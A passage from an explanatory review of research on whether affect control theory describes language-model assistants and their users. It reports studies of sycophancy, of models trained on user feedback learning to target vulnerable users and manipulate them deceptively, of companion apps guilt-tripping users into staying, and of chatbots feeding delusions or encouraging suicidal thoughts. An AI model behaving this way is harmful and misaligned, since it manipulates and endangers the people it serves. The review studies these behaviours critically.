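The researchers plan to compare the coach's replies with the therapists' and to test the coach with participants. A related project, *EmoACT* (2025), uses the theory to generate emotions for artificial agents.

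### Can a language model replace human raters?

A language model can rate words directly, whereas emojis measure a sentence only indirectly. This would save people a great deal of work. *Learning affective meanings that derives the social behavior* (2022) estimates that a 5,000-word dictionary requires more than 125,000 ratings and 400 hours of people's time, which is why most dictionaries contain only one or two thousand words. An earlier attempt at automation, *Semi-Supervised Affective Meaning Lexicon Expansion Using Semantic and Distributed Word Representations* (2017), extended human ratings to about three million words, most accurately for evaluation and least accurately for potency.

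Combs, Dametto and colleagues (2025), a group that includes several of the theory's leading researchers, ran the most direct test of language models. In *Affective connotations according to LLMs*, they asked GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 to rate identities, acts, adjectives and settings in American English, French and German. The models' ratings correlated strongly with people's but tended to be too extreme, and the relationships among the three dimensions only loosely resembled those in human ratings. The models tended to do better in English, although this varied with the dimension and the type of word.

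Other studies report each dimension separately, using the psychologists' terms valence, dominance and arousal, which correspond closely to evaluation, potency and activity. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o 20 times on a standard list of English words. Its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal. The corresponding figures for the typical rater in Heise's American data were 0.83 for evaluation and about 0.6 for activity. The two studies used different words, and averaging 20 runs gives GPT-4o an advantage over one person, but it still seems to predict the average rating at least as well as an ordinary rater does.

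Part of the difficulty with activity comes from the task rather than the models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) includes a test in which researchers predicted the ratings of 8,725 words from the ratings of other words with similar associations. The associations came either from people or from fairly small or old language models. A perfect prediction would score 1.

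| Source of the associations | Valence | Dominance | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Arousal was the hardest to predict even from people's own associations, and the models were only slightly behind.

The choice of model affects ratings of how lively things feel (arousal) more than ratings of how good they feel (valence). In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) collected 74.9 million word ratings from ten models with downloadable weights. They divided the variation in ratings into what the models shared, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, its idiosyncratic ratings of particular words, and random noise. Idiosyncratic ratings accounted for 4.8 per cent of the variation in valence but 22.6 per cent in arousal. A designer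 who replaced one model with another would therefore get similar valence ratings but could get rather different arousal ratings. The arousal figure may be inflated, because the instructions numbered that scale backwards, from 1 for excited to 9 for calm, and some models may have mixed up the two ends for some words.

Kriegmair and Wulff found average correlations with human ratings of 0.48 to 0.67. These are much lower than Ogg and colleagues' result, but they average over 14 kinds of rating, including how strongly a word evokes a taste or a smell.

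Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the results may not hold for the much more capable models of late 2026. The newest evidence suggests that some of the gap remains. *Cultura Ignota*, a conference paper from August 2026, compares EPA ratings collected that year from ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini with human ratings from North America, Asia, Africa and Europe. It concludes that the chatbots' ratings differ from those of every human culture compared.

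This result is less damaging than it may seem. The human ratings date from 1980 to 2015, so some of the difference could reflect changes in how people feel about the words, although the Canadian ratings described earlier changed only modestly over 14 years. A chatbot that exaggerated American sentiments would also count as distinct from every culture, even if it ranked most words as Americans do.

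### From words to events

Rating words is only the first step, because the theory also predicts how an event changes impressions of the people involved. In *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)*, Tak (2025) describes a test of whether language models can do this. Tak and three colleagues generated nearly 26,000 events, each with an actor, an act and a recipient, and compared the models' impressions with the theory's predictions. The models' impressions depended mostly on who the actor was. The study itself, *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions*, covers GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 3 that differ in how their developers trained them to suit human preferences. This training had inconsistent effects and moved some models further from the theory's predictions.

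In the earlier tutoring example, giving an order instead of a suggestion lowered the tutor's evaluation by about 1.5. A model based only on the actor would miss this drop. It would also predict that a tutor who gives orders feels as good as one who makes suggestions, whereas the theory predicts that the tutor who gives orders feels bad.

Tak and colleagues compared the models with the theory's equations, not with new human ratings, so disagreement between them could reflect errors in the equations. Such errors seem unlikely to explain a result this large, since the equations come from people's ratings of events.

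A designer can avoid the problem by using the language model only to rate words and using Heise's equations to calculate how a user will react. Both chatbots described above use the theory for this calculation. A program that used the language model to predict the reaction instead would underestimate the effect of a harsh remark. It would also learn little about users from their actions, because no action would seem out of character.

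### What the errors would do to predictions about a user

The equations can still give a designer wrong results if the ratings of words are bad. A high correlation only means that the model's ratings rise and fall with people's, so it stays the same if the model exaggerates every rating by the same proportion. But the exaggeration increases deflection, which is calculated by squaring the gaps between ratings. Suppose a model inflates every rating by 25 per cent. The gap between a student at 1.5 and a failure at -1.5 grows from 3 to 3.75, and its square from 9 to about 14.

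Exaggerated ratings would also make a program like BayesAct give its conclusions too high a probability. In the earlier example, the odds that a complaining student felt like a failure were about 45 to 1. Inflating the ratings for the complaint and both predictions by 25 per cent would raise those odds to about 380 to 1. The program might then settle on the wrong identity after a single remark and treat the user accordingly.

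Exaggeration is fairly easy to correct. A designer can collect human ratings for a few hundred words, measure how far the model's ratings overshoot them, and shrink the rest to match. Errors in how the dimensions relate to one another are harder to fix, because shrinking the ratings doesn't remove them. If a model rated bad things as weak, for instance, it would make the same mistake as the raters in Heise's survey who thought a gunman was powerless.

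Models also make mistakes about potency when they read whole passages. *REGARD* (2026) compares two model judges' scores with human ratings of 300 texts about Russian-language topics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges gave a text about Tajikistan's 1992 elections 0.10 for dominance, while people gave it 0.80. Apparently, the judges responded to the language of crisis, while people responded to the power involved. This was one of the worst disagreements, but a similar mistake could lead a chatbot to treat an angry user as helpless.

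Measuring only whether a text is favourable would miss the difference between kindness and respect. *VIBE* (2026), a benchmark for the feelings that models' texts convey about named people and groups, reports a text about the Rohingya that scored 0.93 for favourability while presenting them as powerless and suffering. Similarly, a chatbot could be consistently kind to Ana and still treat her as someone who can't cope.

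We also learn little about any particular user from the average. In *Demographic Prompting Fails to Bridge the Individual Variability Gap*, Ashcraft, Norman-Tenazas and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's emotional ratings of images matched people's average ratings but not individuals' own, and that adding demographic details to the prompt didn't close the gap. Running a model many times isn't a substitute for asking many people, either. In Ogg and colleagues' study, the model's repeated ratings of an item varied less than ratings from different people.

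A model's stated ratings may still underestimate how much information it holds about a user. *Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) studied models' impressions of prompts along two dimensions from a psychological theory of stereotypes, warmth and competence. The models reported these impressions inconsistently when asked, but the researchers could recover them more consistently from the models' internal activity with a linear probe, a simple statistical technique. The impressions also predicted the quality of the replies and how much they hedged. A chatbot's replies may therefore depend on something like the user's identity even if the chatbot can't give a reliable EPA profile for that identity.

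## Does a trained assistant behave like the people the theory describes?

Affect control theory describes people who can't work out every consequence of their actions, find deflection uncomfortable, have identities of their own to uphold, and share their culture's feelings about identities and acts. BayesAct builds these assumptions into its equations. A trained assistant (a chatbot built on a language model that has learned from text and feedback) has no such equations, so each assumption needs checking separately. The assumption of shared feelings comes closest to holding, because language models' ratings of words correlate with people's, although the models' ratings tend to be more extreme.

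### Feeling as a shortcut

Hoey and MacKinnon explain why people would rely on shared feelings. Predicting what someone will do means comparing possible futures, and the number of futures grows quickly. If there are ten plausible things to say at each turn, a ten-turn conversation can go ten billion ways. Shared expectations reduce the number of futures people have to consider. If everyone expects good people to do good things, nobody has to plan for them doing bad things until it happens. This only works if other people have the same expectations.

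On this account, people rely on shared feelings most when a situation is hard to predict. Hoey and MacKinnon cite experiments in which people cared more about fairness when they were uncertain, and cooperated more when the risks were hard to judge. In predictable situations, calculation works better, and Hoey and MacKinnon expect agents who calculate to defect in games like the prisoner's dilemma.

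An assistant that remembers months of conversations might predict its user fairly well, while the user learns little about how the assistant works. If so, only the user needs the shortcut. In Asghar and Hoey's simulations, some programs began to defect or deceive when they had more time to plan, and an assistant might do the same. It may not need to plan during a conversation, because its training has already compared a huge number of replies and reinforced the ones that scored well.

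However, an assistant can behave as if it used the shortcut even if it doesn't need it. Language models learn from text by people who did rely on shared feelings, and they reproduce many of those people's habits. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave models high- or low-status roles, such as a principal and a teacher, and had them talk to each other. The models showed the main effects of power that psychologists find in people, including in how they coordinated their language and complied with unsafe requests, although the results varied. Affect control theory might therefore predict an assistant's behaviour fairly well in ordinary conversations but fail where training has rewarded different behaviour.

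### Does an assistant have anything like deflection?

In the theory, people repair odd events because deflection bothers them. An assistant's training need not make deflection unpleasant to it. Its replies may usually fit the identities involved simply because it learned from the writing of people, who usually write fitting replies.

The best evidence about what happens inside a model comes from Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling 171 emotions, and extracted a pattern of internal activity for each. The patterns differed mainly in how pleasant and how intense the emotions were, which correspond roughly to evaluation and activity in affect control theory. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of people, the model's dimensions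 correlated with human ratings at 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity.

When a user asked about a contract but hadn't attached it, the pattern for "surprised" rose sharply as the model's reasoning reached the missing file. This differs from deflection because a missing file has nothing to do with anyone's identity, but it shows that a model can register a violated expectation.

The patterns also work differently from emotions in affect control theory. They mostly reflected whatever emotion was relevant to the next few words. The researchers found no lasting emotional state stored in the model's activity, although the model could draw on earlier parts of the conversation. In the theory, a passing emotion is a signal and doesn't drive behaviour, but in Claude the patterns did. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for "loving", "happy" or "calm", the model agreed with users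 more when it shouldn't have. Weakening these patterns made it harsher.

One test message came from someone who believed their paintings predicted disasters. Claude's normal reply politely suggested coincidence and selective memory. When the "loving" pattern was strengthened, Claude called the paintings a gift and encouraged the person to paint sunrises. BayesAct's designers treated what a program does and how it does it as separate choices, but here making Claude warmer also changed what it said. A developer who wanted only a kinder tone could get an assistant that confirms a user's belief that they are a prophet.

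Claude's response to extravagant praise also fits the theory poorly. The theory predicts that people will enjoy such praise even if they then correct it. When a user called Claude "basically perfect", Claude corrected the impression but described the praise as a bit uncomfortable. This is closer to Burke's identity control theory, in which praise that doesn't fit feels bad. But this is only one exchange, and the discomfort may reflect training against flattery. The model gave a more flattered reply before post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

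*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a response to the Anthropic study, asks whether these patterns serve the same function as human emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't test whether the patterns reflect how an event compares with an identity, as emotions do in affect control theory. They also say the patterns don't imply that the model feels anything.

### Whose identity does an assistant uphold?

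If an assistant upheld its own identity, its character should stay much the same whoever it talked to. Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025) tested this with seven models in *Chameleon LLMs*. GPT-4o mini played users with exaggerated personalities, such as a chronic cynic, in situations like asking for a refund. The chatbot always had a helping role but no instructions about its personality. Both sides filled in a personality questionnaire before and after exchanging ten messages each. The researchers ran 1,000 conversations for each model.

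The chatbots' personality scores moved towards the users'. Across the models, the correlation between a user's score on a trait and the change in the chatbot's score was 0.38 for agreeableness, 0.34 for conscientiousness and 0.31 for extraversion. In a longer test with one model, most of the change happened within the first few exchanges. Telling a chatbot not to imitate the user made no significant difference.

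Besides copying users, chatbots became more agreeable with those who were less emotionally stable, as a helper might with an upset customer. Affect control theory predicts this kind of adjustment, because people treat others differently even when their own identity stays the same. The questionnaire can't clearly show whether a chatbot's character changed or only its manner.

The simulated users didn't drift towards the chatbots, but the study's design made this likely, so it may not mean that influence runs only one way. The researchers had told the simulated users who to be. The chatbots had no assigned personalities, so their starting scores probably varied too little to reveal any influence. Xing and colleagues also looked at 600 real conversations with ChatGPT and found similar matching. They had no personality scores for these users, so GPT-4o mini estimated them from the transcripts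 and also answered the questionnaire as the chatbot. Some of the matching could come from using the same model for both.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far three models drifted from their assistant character, using their internal activity rather than questionnaires. The researchers compared each model's activity when it acted as a normal assistant with its activity when it played characters based on 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant. The difference gave them a scale for how assistant-like a reply was. In simulated conversations, the models kept to the assistant character when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. Emotional disclosures were among the messages that caused the most drift.

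The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on that message than on its previous position. In affect control theory, a person pushed out of character acts to get back. These models had a much weaker tendency to return on their own, and a practical question would presumably bring the assistant back just as an emotional one had moved it away.

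Drift can be dangerous. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, a Llama model ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues prevented this by setting a floor on the scale and pushing the model's activity back up whenever it fell below. This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on prompts designed to change the model's character, with no loss on tests of ability. The method resembles the thermostat that inspired Heise, but it adjusts the model's internal activity, whereas people in the theory act to change how they and others seem.

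Other evidence suggests that assistants' characters are becoming more stable, or at least can be. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that a Llama 2 model drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. In *Large Language Models have Chain-of-Affective*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 sad news stories in a row to models from eight families. The models' depression scores generally rose, but their scores for aggression, jealousy and proneness to shame barely changed. This looks like a low mood in someone with a stable identity, although the models' questionnaire answers may partly reflect the content of the stories.

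Training can also make a model keep to a character. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed chatbots that play user-created characters. The rate at which the chatbots broke their character's instructions fell from 26.6 per cent in the second version to 5.8 per cent in the eighth. But a user can give a chatbot a new identity by writing a new description, which isn't possible with a friend or a teacher.

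### What training rewards instead

After learning to predict text, an assistant usually learns from people's choices between replies. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the assistant to get high scores from it. A common formula, which Meta's team also used, is

probability that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^(b - a))

where a and b are the two replies' scores. The formula contains no EPA profiles and no estimate of who the user thinks they are. If people tend to prefer replies that confirm what they believe about themselves, the assistant can learn to give such replies anyway.

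Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge how agreeable the replies were in three collections of human choices. In a collection from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5 per cent of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent; in the rest, the two replies were equally agreeable. Excluding these ties, people chose the more agreeable reply 59 per cent of the time. By the formula, that would give it a score advantage of about 0.36 if nothing else differed. An assistant trained only to maximise the score would then always choose the more agreeable reply. Developers usually limit how far training can change a model, so the real effect should be smaller.

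Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, and agreeing then isn't sycophancy. When users made unsound claims about moral or personal matters, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, favoured agreement by 23.4 percentage points. In another collection, designed to capture diverse values across five countries, people slightly favoured disagreement with such claims. Asking people what they prefer therefore doesn't inevitably lead to sycophancy.

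Earlier experiments show that training on users' feedback can teach a model to encourage harmful behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users talked to a chatbot therapist about problems such as drug use, and rewarded it for encouraging the behaviour. Their backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were like this, the model learned to encourage their behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

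The model learned to recognise vulnerable people from cues in the text because doing so raised its reward, although nobody had given it a theory of identity. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter bad conversations, helped in some cases but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The main weakness is that the researchers decided which simulated users would reward harmful replies. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find and exploit such users, but not how many real users would give that feedback.

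Meta's chatbots are a more recent case with real users. Most of the reward came from trained annotators' judgments of which replies were more engaging. Nie and colleagues also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used the predictions to select training examples. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased engagement in week-long trials, by up to 19.4 per cent on a measure of engagement depth. Across all 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 per cent.

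The choice of training signal could matter for users who think badly of themselves. In Kwang and Swann's review, praise mattered more for people's ratings and confirmation mattered more for their choices. Training on thumbs-ups might therefore produce a chatbot that flatters these users, while training on whether they keep talking might favour one that agrees with their low opinion of themselves. Meta used both signals, and its study doesn't separate users by how they see themselves.

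Developers can also introduce the problem without feedback from users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge that scored replies for values such as supportiveness. Another model had written the instructions for "social harmony", which rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to express such values agreed wrongly with users 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained to express the opposite. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it, while values chosen at random had mixed effects.

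An assistant's memory had a larger effect. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written on behalf of a particular fictional person to draw inappropriate agreement, and varied what came before the message.

| What the model read first | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A short profile of the user | +7.0 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.5 |
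| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| A long personal conversation but no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A long technical conversation but no profile | -1.5 |

Giving the models someone else's profile made little difference, so they were responding to information about the user rather than to any description of a person. This comes closest to showing that trained assistants adapt to something like an identity. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, which suggests developers have a good deal of control over it. The users were fictional and their messages deliberately provocative, so the figures don't show how often this happens in practice.

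Training can also reduce sycophancy. Sofroniew and colleagues found that post-training made Claude's emotional patterns less exuberant and more reflective, and made its replies to flattery blunter. They also mention that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after widespread reports of excessive flattery.

### Do people react to machines as the theory predicts?

Even if the theory describes assistants poorly, it might still describe their users. *Predicting Affective Impressions in Human-Computer Interaction* (Shank, Hammond and Sajjad, 2025) tested whether the theory's equations predict people's impressions of technology after an event.

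The researchers first had Americans rate well-known technologies on the three EPA scales, then paired each technology with the human identity whose profile was closest. A spam bot, for example, was paired with a womanizer. Another 405 people read sentences in which either the technology or its human match helped, failed, pleased or disappointed a person, and rated the one who had acted. Two further experiments, one on conversational technologies such as Siri and Alexa and the other on physical ones such as drones, used a wider range of acts and included sentences in which a person did something to the technology. The researchers counted a prediction as accurate if it was within one point of the average rating.

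| Who or what people rated | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human acting on a person | 86% | 61% | 87% |
| Matched technology acting on a person | 66% | 56% | 77% |
| Conversational technology acting on a person | 68% | 68% | 67% |
| Conversational technology acted on by a person | 64% | 95% | 57% |
| Physical technology acting on a person | 81% | 89% | 73% |
| Physical technology acted on by a person | 58% | 72% | 52% |

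Shank and colleagues conclude that the theory is right about technology roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, which is respectable for equations that come entirely from ratings of people. But the gap between technology and humans was widest, at 20 points, for evaluation, the dimension that matters most for whether an assistant seems kind.

The researchers acknowledge that the one-point limit is arbitrary. With a limit of half a point, accuracy in the first experiment fell to about 35 per cent for technology and 45 per cent for humans. One point is also large compared with the effects being studied, at about two-thirds of the gap in evaluation between the tutor who suggested and the one who commanded. The researchers suggest that accuracy for potency reached 95 per cent because being spoken to does little to change how powerful something seems. If so, predicting no change might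 have been nearly as accurate.

For assistants, the study has two larger gaps. It left out ChatGPT and similar chatbots, which the researchers think people may see as more human, and participants rated only the technology, never the person it acted on. Steering users' feelings depends on how they see themselves after an assistant praises or dismisses them, which the experiments didn't measure. They also didn't test whether people act to restore the impressions they expect, which the researchers name as the next step.

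### Does the mismatch protect users or expose them?

One could conclude that affect control theory is a poor guide to what a trained assistant will do. The assistant has no known drive to reduce deflection, its character depends heavily on the user's latest message, and its training rewards whatever people or other models score highly. How its developer trained it would therefore be a better guide to its behaviour than its EPA profile. On this view, worries based on the theory apply mainly to programs like BayesAct.

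The other conclusion is more troubling. In the theory, people who treat someone badly also threaten their own identity, as the tutor did by commanding, and people push back when others miscast them. If an assistant has no identity to protect, neither restraint applies to it, but the user still reacts as people ordinarily do. A user who grows more hopeless might then meet less resistance from an assistant than from a friend with a firm character.

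These conclusions are compatible, because the first concerns the assistant and the second the relationship. But human restraint often works less well than the second conclusion implies. People who uphold their identities also retaliate, and they can hold a friend to an old, unflattering role. An assistant with less to defend could stay kind to someone who insulted it. Developers can also restrain an assistant in other ways, as Anthropic did with post-training and Lu and colleagues did with their floor.

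The evidence so far suggests that assistants are more likely to agree with users and comfort them than to work out who they are and confirm that identity. Sofroniew and colleagues used eight messages to compare users' emotions with the assistant's, and in all eight the "loving" pattern rose just before Claude replied, whether the user was frightened, bored or annoyed. A program that followed the affect control principle would sometimes treat someone who felt like a failure as a failure. It is less clear what a sycophantic assistant would do, because if Ana writes that she has always been useless at exams, it could please her by agreeing or by telling her she is wrong.

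## Do today's chatbots shift users' feelings this way, and do users notice?

Thousands of people have taken part in experiments on flattering or emotionally demanding chatbots. The researchers weren't testing affect control theory and rarely measured how participants saw themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about identity confirmation. But they show that a short conversation can change how people judge their own conduct, and that people often don't see a chatbot that agrees with them as biased.

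### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

AI companions are chatbots that companies offer as friends or partners. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied what these apps do when users try to leave. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that farewells are useful to study because the user clearly wants to stop.

The team audited six apps and collected 200 replies from each. A language model played the user for a few messages, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". In five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user, most often suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. The share ranged from 14 per cent at Chai to 59 per cent at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never used such tactics, so companies can evidently build companions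 without them. The share across all six apps was 31 per cent.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion either wished them well or used one of five tactics, and they could then stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they intended to stop using the app.

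| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

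The team reported an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, which is so large partly because people who received an ordinary goodbye wrote almost nothing. The hint still kept people for well over a minute longer. In another experiment, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on users having formed a relationship with the chatbot.

Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra messages. Curiosity explained much of the hint's appeal, and anger explained part of the response to all five tactics, as some people wrote back to protest. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. Three quarters of these participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 per cent were polite to the companion, including one who told it to take care of itself too.

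Affect control theory would predict this politeness from people who think of themselves as considerate. But ordinary manners would explain it equally well, and the researchers didn't measure how participants saw themselves.

Of the five tactics, "I exist solely for you" is most like the methods in the earlier example of Ana, the student who failed an exam. It gives the companion a false identity as a dependant and casts the user as someone who is abandoning it. Yet it kept people for the shortest time and caused nearly the strongest backlash. The most effective tactic withheld information and didn't need to give the user a particular identity. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that companion apps can use feelings to hold on to people, but weak evidence that they do so through identity.

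### Being told that you were right

Most of the research on general-purpose assistants concerns sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a past conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and unacceptable.

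Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic version felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, and 0.6 points more likely to want to use the model again. In the other two experiments, participants imagined a conflict and wrote to the other person involved. About 75 per cent of them apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50 per cent after a sycophantic one.

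These experiments compared agreement with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from agreement raising people's confidence and how much from disapproval lowering it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

This combination of results resembles a prediction of affect control theory. Someone who has treated a friend badly can reduce the deflection by making amends or by relabelling what they did. An assistant that describes excluding a friend as "setting a boundary" supplies the new label. Once the person accepts it, the event no longer seems wrong and they see nothing to repair. Cheng and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the sycophantic replies rarely mentioned the other person's point of view. Both explanations could be true, but only the simpler one has any direct evidence.

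Agreement can also make people surer of their opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants briefly discussed a subject such as gun control or abortion with a chatbot that either validated or questioned their views, while a control group talked about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). Sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

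The third experiment separated a sycophantic chatbot's one-sided facts from its validation of users. The facts made people more extreme and certain, while the validation made them enjoy the conversation. So a chatbot that only validated its users might be pleasant to talk to without changing their political views much.

None of these results shows that people respond to having their identities confirmed, because for most people, hearing that they did nothing wrong is both praise and confirmation. Kwang and Swann found the same problem in older research on feedback. Praise and confirmation differ only for someone who thinks badly of their own conduct. Cheng and colleagues count it as sycophancy when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", which flatters the user but contradicts the user's own judgement. If Ana wrote that she was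 useless at exams, an assistant that was sycophantic in this sense might try to persuade her that she wasn't.

Some real conversations look more like altercasting. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages, for example by describing the user's idea as potential "multibillion-dollar IP". In another 3.6 per cent, they claimed that other people admired the user. Chatbots commonly rephrased what the user had written and then added that it made them unique. This moves a person towards a better and more powerful identity in small steps, each starting from something the person has just put forward. But these were logs of delusional spirals, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary use, and logs alone can't show whether the chatbot caused the delusions or followed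 them.

### Loneliness, mood and dependence over several weeks

A single conversation can't show whether the effects last. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. A quarter of them talked to no chatbot. Each of the others had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, about matters where agreement might do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The table compares the sycophantic version with the neutral one, in standard deviations.

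| Outcome | Effect of sycophancy | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning to the chatbot rather than close friends and family for advice | +0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | -0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | -0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | -0.08 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above specific people in one's life | +0.11 | No |

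The two significant effects are small. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. People didn't withdraw from others, but their friends and families seem to have compared less well with the sycophantic chatbot. People felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points in the neutral group but only 0.13 in the sycophantic group.

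These researchers' closest measure of identity confirmation was whether people felt understood, since people presumably feel understood when others see them as they see themselves. Feeling understood also seems to be what attracts people. In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three versions, without labels, and 55 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easy to talk to, and were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. However, people may also call a chatbot understanding simply because it is nice to them.

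Hoey and Schröder's model predicts that people will eventually prefer someone less flattering, but the three-week trial is weak evidence against this. Participants felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks went on, and they remained as inclined to ask it for advice. However, they received a bonus for finishing, and three weeks may be too short for the effect to appear.

Mood changed less than preferences did. People felt better right after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the other versions, but their general emotional wellbeing didn't differ between the groups. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as consistent with three other recent studies of similar length. One of them, by Luettgau and colleagues, concluded that people tend to follow an AI's advice about their personal lives but don't feel better as a result.

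Other evidence is mixed. De Freitas told Karpas that his team had earlier found that companions made people less lonely. Ibrahim and colleagues mention surveys in which people who often have personal conversations with AI report more anxiety and depression, though anxious and depressed people may be more likely to seek out such conversations. If the conversations left people's identities unchanged, affect control theory would predict a pleasant feeling that fades, but almost any theory of mood could be consistent with that.

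Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the effects were no larger for people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. They don't mention testing whether the effects varied with self-esteem, the characteristic that would best distinguish confirmation from flattery.

### Do people notice?

Affect control theory predicts that people will find it strange when a chatbot treats them as the wrong kind of person but notice little when it confirms their identity. Reactions to companion apps roughly follow this pattern. The reply "You're leaving already?", which a friend might well say, barely increased people's intention to stop using the app. A reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm to keep them in the conversation, which friends don't usually do, increased it by 28 points. But nobody collected EPA ratings of these replies, so how strange each one is remains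 a matter of judgement.

Experiments on sycophancy fit the pattern better. Rathje and colleagues found that people viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both kinds to take a side. In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants were about equally likely to call the sycophantic and critical models objective or fair. This matters because the published version found that sycophancy had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective.

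People may also have stopped noticing flattery because it is so common. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a language model to rate conversations with GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o on 30 tasks, and on average both assistants were agreeable and flattering without being told to be. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an ordinary assistant about the same as two deliberately sycophantic ones for respect, satisfaction and trust. Only the assistant instructed to be objective stood out, scoring 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version.

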